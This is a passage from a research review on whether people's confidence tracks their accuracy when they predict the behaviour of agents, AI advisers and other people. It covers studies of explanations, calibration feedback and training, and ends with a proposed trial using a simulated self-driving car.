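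Amitai and Amir compared average confidence between groups, not between right and wrong answers. Other studies of agent explanations have also found that average confidence differed little between groups. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), it ranged only from 3.80 to 4.04 across three kinds of explanation in two experiments, with no significant differences. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people's confidence in their answers did not depend much on which kind of video summary they watched. These averages don't show whether people were more confident when they were right.

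### Confidence on right and wrong answers

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people's confidence with their understanding of the goals of Ms. Pacman agents. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) The researchers trained four agents to pursue different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation. For each question, they saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, chose its goal from the four, and rated their confidence from "very unconfident" to "very confident".

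People were right 35% of the time, while guessing would have given 25%. Only 37% of the 182 answers they were "very confident" about were right, which shows clear overconfidence even though they rated their confidence in words rather than numbers.

Towers and colleagues published how many answers people gave at each confidence level and what share were right, which is enough to calculate the area under the ROC curve for each type of explanation (0.5 is chance).

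| Explanation | Right answers | Right when confident or very confident | Area | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment | 53% | 57% | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 35% | 37% | 0.51 | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 29% | 28% | 0.47 | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what affects the next action | 23% | 24% | 0.53 | 3.23 |

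The areas near 0.5 in the last three rows aren't surprising, because people who are mostly guessing can't tell which of their guesses are right. But they should have noticed that they were guessing. Instead, they said they were "confident" or "very confident" in 49% of these answers, and only 29% of those confident answers were right.

The video is a better test of discrimination because people had learned something from it. Their accuracy rose from 31% when they were "unconfident" to 60% when they were "very confident", but most answers fell in the middle of the scale, so the area under the curve was still only 0.56. The link between confidence and correctness was about as weak among the people who checked a robot's rules for Siu and colleagues. These areas can mislead because they come from pooled answers. The survey data are public, so researchers could calculate an area for each participant,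 although each would rest on only four answers per explanation.

People's general ratings were an even worse guide. People felt they understood the agent's goal almost as well from a sentence about its next action (3.50) as from the video (3.56), but with the sentence they got the goal right about half as often. The sentence may have felt informative just because it was easy to read. When people saw the sentence, they chose "survive" and "eat dots" much more often than the other goals, perhaps because they would expect a Pacman player to want those things.

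The test was hard, and some participants said the survey or the explanations were confusing. The survey also had no attention checks after the introductory questions. These problems probably lowered accuracy, but they don't explain why confused people would report being confident.

### Do explanations correct confidence?

The ASQ-IT sessions show how an explanation could correct someone's confidence. A person has an idea about the agent, asks for clips that could show it is wrong, and changes their mind if the clips contradict it. However, the results from Towers and colleagues suggest that explanations make people feel informed without making them much more accurate. This would resemble the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work.

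Neither interpretation is well established. Towers and colleagues gave every group an explanation, so their participants might have been just as confident after seeing only a picture of the game. They argue that earlier studies, including the one by Huber and colleagues, also found poor performance despite high confidence. But Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction, which was lower in the groups that understood the agents better.

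More consistently, studies find that confidence hardly changes with the explanation. Better clips made people much more accurate at choosing between Frogger agents but didn't noticeably change how sure they were. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations that language models wrote to help people make predictions from data. People were more often right when they were more confident, but the type of explanation didn't substantially change this relationship. It was stronger for census data than for student data, so it seems to depend more on the task than on how the explanation is written. The study didn't involve agents with objectives, so it is only indirect evidence here.

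Explanations can also make people less positive about an agent. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and found that people who received no explanation were more positive about the system's correctness than people who received a full one. This result concerns people's confidence in the agent rather than in their own answers.

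Unlike most of these explanations, ASQ-IT lets users look for evidence against their own ideas. This is probably its main advantage, but the experiment couldn't isolate its effect because ASQ-IT users also saw different clips from everyone else. A fairer comparison would pair each ASQ-IT user with someone who watches the same clips without choosing them. If the users' confidence matched their accuracy better than their partners' did, the improvement would have to come from choosing what to test.

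## Evidence from people predicting other people

Psychologists have compared confidence with accuracy in judgements of other people for decades. In one standard design that suits this question well, a participant predicts what a particular person will do and says how likely the prediction is to be right. Researchers then check the prediction against that person's own answer.

Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, ran five studies of this kind. Students predicted which of two responses a fellow student would give to hypothetical dilemmas, laboratory situations and questions about everyday behaviour, and stated their confidence as a percentage. In the fifth study, they could also bet on either their prediction or a simple game of chance. Someone who claims to be 80% sure but would rather bet on a 70% chance is less confident than they claim.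 The bets supported the stated percentages, so they are easier to interpret than a rating of 3 out of 7.

Students were overconfident with every type of question. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, puts the gap between confidence and accuracy at roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. That figure covers these studies and related ones in which people also predicted their own behaviour, more than 10,000 judgements in all. Even students who predicted their roommates were right much less often than their confidence implied, as were students who predicted someone they had interviewed.

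### Ignoring what most people do

Overconfidence was most likely when a prediction went against the base rate, the share of people in general who respond in a given way. For example, suppose 80% of students would hand in a wallet they found, but a student who considers his roommate selfish is 75% sure that the roommate would keep it. The odds that a student in general would keep the wallet are 1 to 4, while 75% confidence means odds of 3 to 1. To justify that confidence, signs of selfishness like the roommate's would have to be 12 times as common among students who would keep the wallet as among those who would hand it in. If they are only twice as common, the odds rise to 1 to 2, and the prediction has a 33% chance of being right.

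Brenner and colleagues had 206 Stanford students describe themselves on three dimensions, such as introvert or extrovert, and answer 78 questions about their habits and preferred jobs. Another 39 students saw only a three-word profile, such as "introvert, analytic, decisive", and predicted the answers. Their confidence averaged 72%, but only 60% of their predictions were right. In a repeat of the study in Tel Aviv, with prizes for the most accurate predictors, confidence was 77% and accuracy 57%.

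Other Stanford students, who saw no profile, estimated how many of their peers would give each answer. For the two profiles in the study, these estimates had correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 with the real answers, compared with 0.48 and 0.55 for the predictions made from the profiles. The predictors would have done better to ignore the profile and think about students in general, though in Tel Aviv this was true of only one of the two profiles. Their predictions agreed almost perfectly with another group's judgments of which answer best suited the profile. People seem to have considered only whether an answer fit the profile, such as whether an introvert would say it.

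Half of the Stanford predictors estimated what percentage of students with the profile had given each answer, to test some critics' argument that overconfidence disappears when people estimate frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. They were just as overconfident as the other half. The hard-easy effect, people's tendency to look overconfident on hard questions, is a better objection, because the predictors' accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

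### Surer with time, but hardly more accurate

Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, tested whether longer acquaintance helps by studying couples who had been dating for between three weeks and six years. In each of the 57 couples they analysed, one partner filled in four questionnaires. The other predicted the answers, rated their own confidence, and estimated how many predictions were exactly right.

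| Questionnaire | Mean confidence | Thought exactly right | Exactly right | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 78% | 61% | 36% | 0.17 |
| Self-esteem | 82% | 66% | 44% | 0.53 |
| Abilities and looks | 79% | 52% | 30% | −0.09 |
| Favourite activities | 81% | 59% | 29% | 0.16 |

People overestimated the share of their answers that were exactly right by 22 to 30 percentage points. Their confidence ratings were even higher than these estimates, probably because they counted near misses as right in their ratings. Comparing their 81% confidence with their 29% exact accuracy would therefore exaggerate their overconfidence.

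For the correlations in the last column, Swann and Gill measured accuracy more leniently, by how closely the predictions rose and fell with the partner's answers. Only the correlation for self-esteem was statistically significant. On the other questionnaires, people who were more confident that they knew their partner were barely more accurate than people who were less confident. These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether each person could tell which of their own predictions to doubt.

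People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires, and people in longer relationships were more confident on one. Neither involvement nor length predicted accuracy on the forgiving measure. On a second measure, which compares couples with one another, more involved people were more accurate about favourite activities. On this measure, more confident people were slightly more accurate about sexual history but slightly less accurate about abilities and looks.

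Confidence might have been higher in long relationships only because less confident couples had split up early. To test this, Swann and Gill followed 40 students who had not known their roommates before the semester. Over six weeks, mean confidence rose from 63% to 70%. Accuracy also rose slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.12).

A study of 40 people can easily miss a small improvement, so the roommate result doesn't establish that accuracy stayed the same. The reported statistics imply that confidence rose by 0.43 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.25, measured against how much the changes varied between individuals. Confidence grew more clearly than accuracy, but the roommates may well have learned something about each other.

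### Why a rich impression feels like a correct one

Swann and Gill's explanation is that people judge how much they know about someone by how rich their impression is, meaning how much information it contains and how well that information fits together. For example, a woman learns that her new boyfriend gives to charity, seems innocent and goes to church. She takes these facts together as signs that he is moral and becomes surer that he has had few sexual partners. The facts may have nothing to do with his sexual history, but they make her impression of him more complete, and answers come to mind more easily.

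To test this, the researchers asked 55 people to spend five minutes writing a description of their dating partner. To measure how rich each person's impression was, judges rated how much information the description contained and how well it fit together, and a computer timed how quickly the person predicted the partner's answers. People in longer or more involved relationships had richer impressions, and people with richer impressions were more confident. Adding direct links from length or involvement to confidence did not improve a statistical model that already included richness.

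That fits the explanation, but Swann and Gill took all the measurements on one occasion, so confident people may write fuller descriptions and answer faster. They also didn't measure accuracy in this study, so the claim that richness leaves accuracy unchanged is based on the first two studies, which used length and involvement as stand-ins for richness.

Other research suggests that people have some idea of when they are right. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that, in a study of first impressions led by Jeremy Biesanz, people who thought they had judged someone's personality moderately well were the most accurate, and highly confident people did no better. People also felt more accurate when they had rated the other person as typical, for example as friendly rather than quarrelsome, which was sensible because most people are fairly typical.

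The results from the self-esteem questionnaire fit this account. It was the only questionnaire on which Swann and Gill found a significant link between confidence and their lenient measure of accuracy. Students' predictions of their roommates' self-esteem were just as accurate when compared with the answers of someone else's roommate, so students did well by describing a typical student. Confidence may be most informative when the person being predicted is much like everyone else.

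Swann and Gill also warn that they tested knowledge of people across many settings, and that people may find it easier to predict how someone behaves around them. In *On What It Means to Know Someone* (2004), the same two psychologists found that group members agreed more about how another member behaves in familiar settings than in unfamiliar ones. People can agree and still be wrong, but the result gives some reason to expect better judgement in familiar settings. A passenger may similarly know what a car does on the daily commute while being badly wrong about its objective.

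### Do people know how well they read others?

People who can't tell which of their predictions to doubt might still know how good they are at judging others overall. *Mind-Reading and Metacognition* (Ames and Kammrath, 2004) tested this with business students. In one study, 143 students watched 15 video scenes and answered a factual question about each, such as which of two people was the other's boss. In the other, 164 students negotiated in pairs over the sale of a family business, then reported their own intentions and feelings and guessed their partner's. Students in both studies estimated how well they had done compared with their classmates.

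These estimates correlated only weakly with performance (0.12 to 0.16). On the video test, the bottom quarter of the class placed themselves at the 56th percentile on average but were at the 10th. The top quarter placed themselves at the 65th and were at the 87th.

The contrast between the worst and the best students is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could arise even if everyone guessed "60th" regardless of how they had done. The worst students would then greatly overestimate their rank, and the best would underestimate it. The low correlations are more informative, but they are low partly because the test was noisy. The video test had a reliability of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Correcting for this in the usual way raises its correlation from 0.15 to about 0.23, which is still weak.

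Students who rated themselves highly on the video task tended to rate themselves highly on the negotiation too, but doing well on the videos didn't predict doing well in the negotiation. More narcissistic students also gave higher estimates without being more accurate. People's confidence that they can read others seems to reflect their general opinion of themselves more than their record.

Moore and Healy distinguish overplacement, which is ranking oneself too highly relative to others, from overprecision, which is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. A passenger could wrongly think they understand self-driving cars better than most people do, yet have confidence that matches their accuracy when predicting whether the car will merge. Ames and Kammrath mention two earlier studies that compared different judgements by the same person, and both found a small positive link between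 confidence and accuracy. Asking people how confident they are in each prediction about a robot therefore seems more promising than asking a general question, as Dragan and Srinivasa did about the robot HERB, though none of these studies of people compared the two methods with robots.

### Confidence before and after explaining

People can also overestimate how well they understand machines. Waytz (2017) suggests in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that most people, if asked, would say they know how a refrigerator works, but few could explain it step by step. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood a device, tried to explain how it works, and then rated their understanding lower.

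The drop in people's ratings suggests that they discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain something, but the attempt may also make them more humble in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If this humility lowered every rating by the same amount, it would reduce overconfidence without helping people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The drop also doesn't show how overconfident anyone was, because it compares one rating with another, not with a test score.

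The illusion may also not extend to predicting behaviour. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributes it to features that explanatory understanding has and other forms of knowledge lack. A passenger who can't explain how a car's sensors and software work may still know that it values safety over speed. A closer equivalent to the studies of refrigerators and other devices would be to ask the passenger to explain why the car would go ahead at the next merge, including what it would gain and give up. Someone who couldn't explain the gains and losses might become less sure, but the device studies don't test this.

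### What carries over to robots

Swann and Gill studied only people, but the mechanism they propose could easily apply to robots. If a car greets its passenger by name, chats about the route and brakes gently at traffic lights, the passenger forms a rich impression of it but learns little about how it weighs time against closeness to other vehicles. If the mechanism carries over, these details should make the passenger more confident in predicting the next merge, but no more accurate. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same merges and giving only one group the irrelevant details.

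When people judge each other, they can assume the other person wants what most people want, and they will often be right. That assumption is riskier with a robot, which may not have those motives. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, people still tended to expect humanlike movement after watching the robot HERB reach differently. They didn't rate their confidence in each answer, so we don't know whether assuming the robot was humanlike also made them more confident.

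A robot may also be more consistent than a person. If a roommate does the same thing in a given situation only 80% of the time, even someone who knows them perfectly can't predict them correctly more often than that, so 95% confidence is too high. If a car always takes the best-scoring path, someone who knows its objective could be right every time, so very high confidence can be justified. But because the car is consistent, a passenger who wrongly thinks it is pushy will be wrong at every close merge of the same kind, whereas an erratic human driver would sometimes happen to do what they predicted. People could therefore be more justifiably certain about robots than about other people, but also more badly wrong, and the studies of people can't show which is more common.

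Researchers who study people have to rely on what those people report. A partner may lie about their sexual history, and a negotiator may not know their own intentions. With a simulated car, the researcher can set the objective and calculate the right answer for any situation. (This is less straightforward for a robot that has learned its behaviour, because it may not do exactly what its reward calls for.)

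Researchers who know a car's objective can run an experiment that would be very hard to run with roommates. Half of the passengers ride in a pushy car and half in a cautious one, but they see only easy merges, where both cars drive identically. The researcher tells everyone that the two kinds are equally common, then asks whether their car will go ahead or behind at a close merge. Since both groups have seen the same thing, they should give the same mix of answers, and on average half will be wrong, so any average confidence above 50% would be overconfidence.

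## Trials of feedback and training

Suppose the passengers who have seen only easy merges now watch their car handle a close one, and about half learn that they predicted it wrongly. Those passengers have a new example of how the car drives and a reason to be less sure next time. Whether their confidence then matches their understanding any better may depend on the kind of feedback they get.

With outcome feedback, a tester tells the passenger whether each prediction was right. Passengers get some of this feedback just by riding in the car, provided they make predictions and remember them. With calibration feedback, the tester shows the passenger how their confidence compares with their record, for example that they were right on only 6 of the 10 predictions they made with 90% confidence. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* used similar feedback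 in a memory task, where one group predicted how well they would do and then learned how accurate that prediction was. Feedback on the steps of a task concerns the work that leads to an answer. For example, a program might point out that a sketched route breaks one of the robot's rules, without revealing whether the final answer is right.

### What feedback could do for User A

User A predicted a car's path in ten situations, rated their confidence at 90% every time and was right six times. If a tester points this out, A might start saying 60% every time. That would remove A's overconfidence and cut the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24. But A would still give right and wrong answers the same rating, so discrimination would stay at chance.

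The correction can also backfire. Suppose A's next test covers an ordinary commute, on which A gets 9 out of 10 right.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Awkward merges: 6 of 10 right | Ordinary commute: 9 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|
| Says 90% every time | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Says 60% every time | 0.24 | 0.18 |

On the commute, User A's new habit doubles the penalty. A has learned how hard one test was, which doesn't help on an easier or harder one. User A will look like a success in a trial that measures only calibration, on questions much like the training questions.

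### Feedback on the steps: building examples of what a robot might do

In 2024, Hurley and colleagues tried to help people judge whether a robot that obeys a set of rules always wins, a task that Siu and colleagues' participants had found very hard. Of the 55 adults who took part, four thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers analysed those four people's results separately. They split the other 51 into three groups.

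Each participant judged ten sets of rules. The robot won if it reached its goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Participants answered "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would average 50% accuracy, and then rated their confidence. They earned $2 for each right answer on top of $15 for taking part.

The control group simply answered, while the other two groups had to draw example paths first. They had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program also checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

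| | Control | Examples | Examples with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Gave up (left out of the rows above) | 4 of 17 | 3 of 18 | 1 of 16 |

People who constructed examples spent about twice as long on the task, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.453). The reported F statistic, 0.0804, probably has a misplaced decimal point, since 0.804 would give that p-value.

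The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. With 15 people left in the feedback group and 13 in the control group, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The scoring also put the feedback group at a slight disadvantage, because its members could give up on a question after three failed paths and guess, but the researchers marked these guesses as wrong. This happened on only 8 of 160 questions, so scoring the guesses differently could not have produced a large gain.

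Hurley and colleagues also predicted that constructing examples would make people's confidence match their correctness better. In the main text, they compare the groups' average confidence, which was similar (p = 0.699), but that comparison doesn't test the prediction.

In an appendix, Hurley and colleagues compare confidence on right and wrong answers within each group and find no significant difference in any of them. Because they ran three such tests, they required a p-value below about 0.016. The group that constructed examples without feedback came closest, with a p-value of 0.040, and they still describe this approach as promising.

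That seems optimistic. A near miss in one group doesn't show that this group did better than the others, and it would be strange if constructing examples helped only people who never learned whether their examples were good. About a third of the paths in that group broke the rules. The plan was to compare the link between confidence and accuracy across the groups, but the appendix only gives each group's correlation separately. These correlations compare people with one another, not each person's right and wrong answers, and they are very imprecise. The control group's was 0.55, but with 13 people the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.84.

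The program gave feedback on the paths people drew, not on their answers or confidence. Someone who draws three winning paths can still miss a losing one, and positive feedback may make them surer of a wrong answer. One participant used examples better, by looking for ways to lose: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing paths, or having software find them. Either could make people more accurate, but they would still need another way to learn how often they are right when they feel sure.

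### Calibration feedback for people who use AI advice

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested calibration feedback on people who predicted strangers' incomes from short profiles. They wanted to help people decide when to take an AI's advice, since someone too sure of their own answer will reject correct advice.

In one experiment, 241 people made 10 predictions to get used to the task and then 20 more that counted. A control group just rated their confidence in each one. A second group first had to say what in the profile pointed to the opposite answer and why they might be wrong. A third group could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. A fourth group got feedback on 20 extra predictions before making the ones that counted. After each extra prediction, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. After all 20, they saw a chart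 of their accuracy at different levels of confidence. They got no feedback on the final 20.

Feedback and thinking of the opposite reduced people's calibration error compared with the control group, but betting did not. To calculate this error, the researchers group a person's answers by stated confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy at each level. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more answers. If User A switched from "90%" to "60%", this error would fall from 0.30 to 0 with no gain in discrimination.

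It's also unclear why the calibration error fell. All three methods made people more accurate than the control group, and an overconfident person who gets more answers right becomes better calibrated without changing their confidence. People can also lower their calibration error by using fewer levels of confidence. If someone who is perfectly calibrated in the long run answers 20 questions and spreads their answers evenly over five levels from 55% to 95%, luck alone will give them a calibration error of about 0.16 on average. If they instead say "75%" every time, and have a 75% chance of being right each time, the error will average only about 0.08, but their confidence will be much less useful.

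Ma and colleagues counted wrong answers given with high confidence and right answers given with low confidence, which is the closest they come to measuring discrimination. Neither count differed significantly between the groups.

Participants were poor judges of whether the methods had worked. The control group had the worst calibration but was more likely than the feedback group to say that their confidence was appropriate. Perhaps the people who got feedback had seen more of their own mistakes.

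In a further experiment with 117 people, an AI that was right 75% of the time gave advice and showed how confident it was. About half of the participants had a session of calibration feedback first. They were better calibrated than the others and less likely to reject correct advice, but no less likely to follow wrong advice. They also tended to go with the more confident answer, their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but led to more errors when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

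The people who got feedback were also more accurate before they saw any advice. This may be due to practice, since they had answered 20 extra questions and seen the answers, while the control group had seen only a few demonstration tasks. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of calibration feedback from the effects of outcome feedback and practice. They also tested people only on more income predictions, so we don't know whether the benefits would carry over to a different task.

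### When an AI's confidence changes the user's own

An AI that displays its confidence can change how confident people are in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and another 40 alone. In the AI round, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of the questions and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. Participants were right 64% of the time without its help.

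People's average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it. When they worked alone again, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Whether this helped depended on how confident they were to begin with. The table shows three invented people who each move halfway towards an AI that is 80% confident, and the number of participants in a similar position while working with the AI.

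| | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap between them | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, but less sure than the AI | 64% | 70% → 75% | 6 → 11 points | 201 |
| Overconfident and surer than the AI | 64% | 90% → 85% | 26 → 21 points | 25 |
| Underconfident and less sure than the AI | 68% | 60% → 70% | 8 → 2 points | 44 |

Most participants were in the first row, where moving closer to the AI's confidence makes calibration worse. The AI's confidence suited its own accuracy, but these participants were adopting it even though they were right less often than the AI.

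More confident people were slightly more accurate before they worked with the AI (a correlation of 0.17), but the correlation was close to zero while they worked with it and afterwards. This suggests people's confidence became a worse guide to who was good at the task, though it doesn't show whether each person became worse at spotting their own mistakes.

About half of the participants learned after every question whether they had answered correctly. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than the other participants' did, and by the final stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Outcome feedback may therefore keep people from adopting a machine's level of confidence, perhaps because it reminds them how often they are wrong.

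The main weakness of the experiment is that everyone worked with the AI. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so growing surer with practice would also have moved their confidence towards the AI's. But some people who started out surer than the AI became less confident, which a general rise can't explain. A group that made all 120 predictions alone would show how much of the change was due to the AI.

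If the same thing happens in cars, a display showing "95% sure" about a merge could make passengers more confident in their predictions about the next merge, even if they don't understand the car's trade-offs any better.

### Learning to correct a machine's confidence

People can learn to allow for an AI's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the only useful clue was how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time.

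| The AI's confidence | Accuracy on trials 1 to 10 | Accuracy on trials 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Most people learned quickly, except when the AI's confidence was reversed. In that case, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

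Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a simple model:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. In the model, b is how much a person trusts the AI in general, and w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprising the result was. For example, the overconfident AI was almost always wrong when it said "50%". By the model's estimate, people at first treated this as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, b had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9, which lowered their estimate to about 13%. To cope with reversed confidence, people had to give it a negative weight (w), and many never did.

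Learning to interpret an AI's confidence differs from correcting one's own. Someone who interpreted the AI's confidence perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, so participants only had to learn what the numbers meant. But if User A says "90%" every time, no reinterpretation of those ratings would reveal which answers are wrong. Siu and colleagues' participants were only slightly more confident when they were right, so reinterpreting their confidence would also have achieved little.

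A machine's confidence is also easier to study because it appears on the screen as a number, which the person watching can compare with the result. People trying to correct their own confidence have to notice how sure they feel, remember it, and resist revising the memory once they know the answer. Participants never rated their own confidence, so this experiment measured neither their calibration nor their discrimination. Li and Steyvers also didn't test whether people could apply what they had learned to a different AI.

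### Can people train their own confidence?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried intensive training in 1980. People gave 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback on them. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. This is roughly what would happen if people, like User A, mostly learned a single adjustment, such as "go lower".

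More recent experiments separate people's average confidence from how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) trained 61 people over eight sessions of 270 questions each. Participants judged which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A program kept adjusting the brightness so that everyone was right about 75% of the time and changes in their confidence would not simply reflect improvement at the task.

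After every 27 questions, participants received points. One group earned them for how closely their confidence matched whether their answers were correct, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, and the other for the difficulty of the images they could tell apart. Both groups took tests without feedback before and after the training, including a memory task they hadn't trained on.

The group that received feedback on confidence improved on this calibration score, and the improvement carried over to the memory task. The other group got slightly worse. However, much of the improvement may have come from learning how the scoring worked. The score treated the four ratings as 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. With only two images to choose from, a guess is right half the time. Someone who rates a guess as 1 ("very low confidence") gets an average score of 0.50, but would get 0.72 by rating it 2 or 3. They can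 raise their score just by giving higher ratings, even if they have no idea which of their answers are wrong. The trained group's average confidence did rise in the first session.

Carpenter and colleagues also found some sign of better discrimination, meaning that confidence better separated right from wrong answers. Their measure, which allowed for how well people did the task, improved gradually in the trained group, and significantly more than in the other group (p = 0.011). Higher ratings alone can't easily explain this, because discrimination went down when the researchers simulated a general rise in confidence. They couldn't establish whether the improvement carried over to the memory task.

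Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues later doubted that the training had worked at all. In their preregistered plan, *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, they pointed to inconsistent instructions and problems with how participants earned rewards. For *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022), they ran a new version of the experiment with rewards in every session and instructions that matched the scoring. They found moderate evidence that training had no effect and called earlier claims premature. Their result is a better guide than the original because they fixed its known problems and committed to their plan beforehand, though the evidence doesn't rule out a small benefit.

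Simple outcome feedback seems no better at improving discrimination. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports two experiments on a perceptual task with 518 people, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. Even after seven days of training, feedback had no effect on how well people did the task or on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, though it did reduce bias in how they responded.

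Feedback could have a different effect on predictions about robots. People comparing two almost equally bright images may have no way to tell which of their answers are wrong. A passenger in a self-driving car often has some clue to whether their prediction is right, such as how tight the gap is or whether they have ever seen the car near a cyclist. Feedback could teach passengers which clues to take seriously.

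Suppose a passenger predicts whether a car will merge ahead or behind in 20 situations. They get 9 of 10 right when the gap is wide but only 5 of 10 when it is tight. If a tester tells them only that they were right 70% of the time, they might state 70% confidence in every later prediction. If the tester gives them the two figures separately, they can state 90% for wide gaps and 50% for tight ones. If they then get the same results on 20 more situations, their Brier score will be 0.17 instead of 0.21, and the area under their ROC curve will be 0.74 instead of 0.5. They would know no more about the car's objective than before, but they would know to watch the road when the gap is tight.

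### A trial for robot objectives

None of these studies gave people calibration feedback on their predictions about a robot's objective. Such a trial would be fairly straightforward to run with a simulated car. All participants would watch the same demonstrations of a car whose objective the researchers had set. They would then predict whether it would go ahead or behind in each of 60 practice situations, and rate their confidence in each prediction from 50% to 100%. After every 20 predictions, each group would see something different.

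| Group | What people see after each block of 20 |
|---|---|
| Practice only | Nothing |
| Outcome feedback | Which of their predictions were right |
| Calibration feedback | How often they have been right at each level of confidence |
| Calibration feedback by situation | The same, with separate figures for wide and tight gaps |

The practice-only group controls for the possibility that people improve just by making more predictions, which Ma and colleagues' experiments couldn't rule out. Some people should also get calibration feedback without being told which predictions were right. A passenger who finds out that the car went behind has in effect seen another demonstration. This may improve their mental model, which would make it hard to tell whether their confidence had also become a better guide to when they're right.

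The figures should accumulate across blocks. Otherwise, a passenger who has one unlucky block might lower their confidence for no good reason.

All participants should receive the same instructions and earn money under the same proper scoring rule in every session. Otherwise, the groups that get feedback might just learn how to use the confidence scale, as may have happened in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment.

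Participants would take a test before the practice and another afterwards, with new situations and no feedback. Each test should include both awkward merges and ordinary driving. If people have only learned to lower their confidence in every situation, they will score better on the awkward merges and worse on the ordinary driving, like User A. Participants should then watch a car with a different objective and predict what it will do. An improvement that carries over to the second car would suggest that they had learned about their own judgement, and not just about the first car.

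The researchers would need to report accuracy, average confidence and discrimination separately. Measuring discrimination would require the most participants. If someone answers 40 test questions and gets 24 right, chance alone gives their area under the curve a standard deviation of about 0.09. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.55 to 0.60, the trial would need more than 50 people in each group, even if everyone were equally good at judging their own answers. Because people differ in this ability, 100 per group would be safer.
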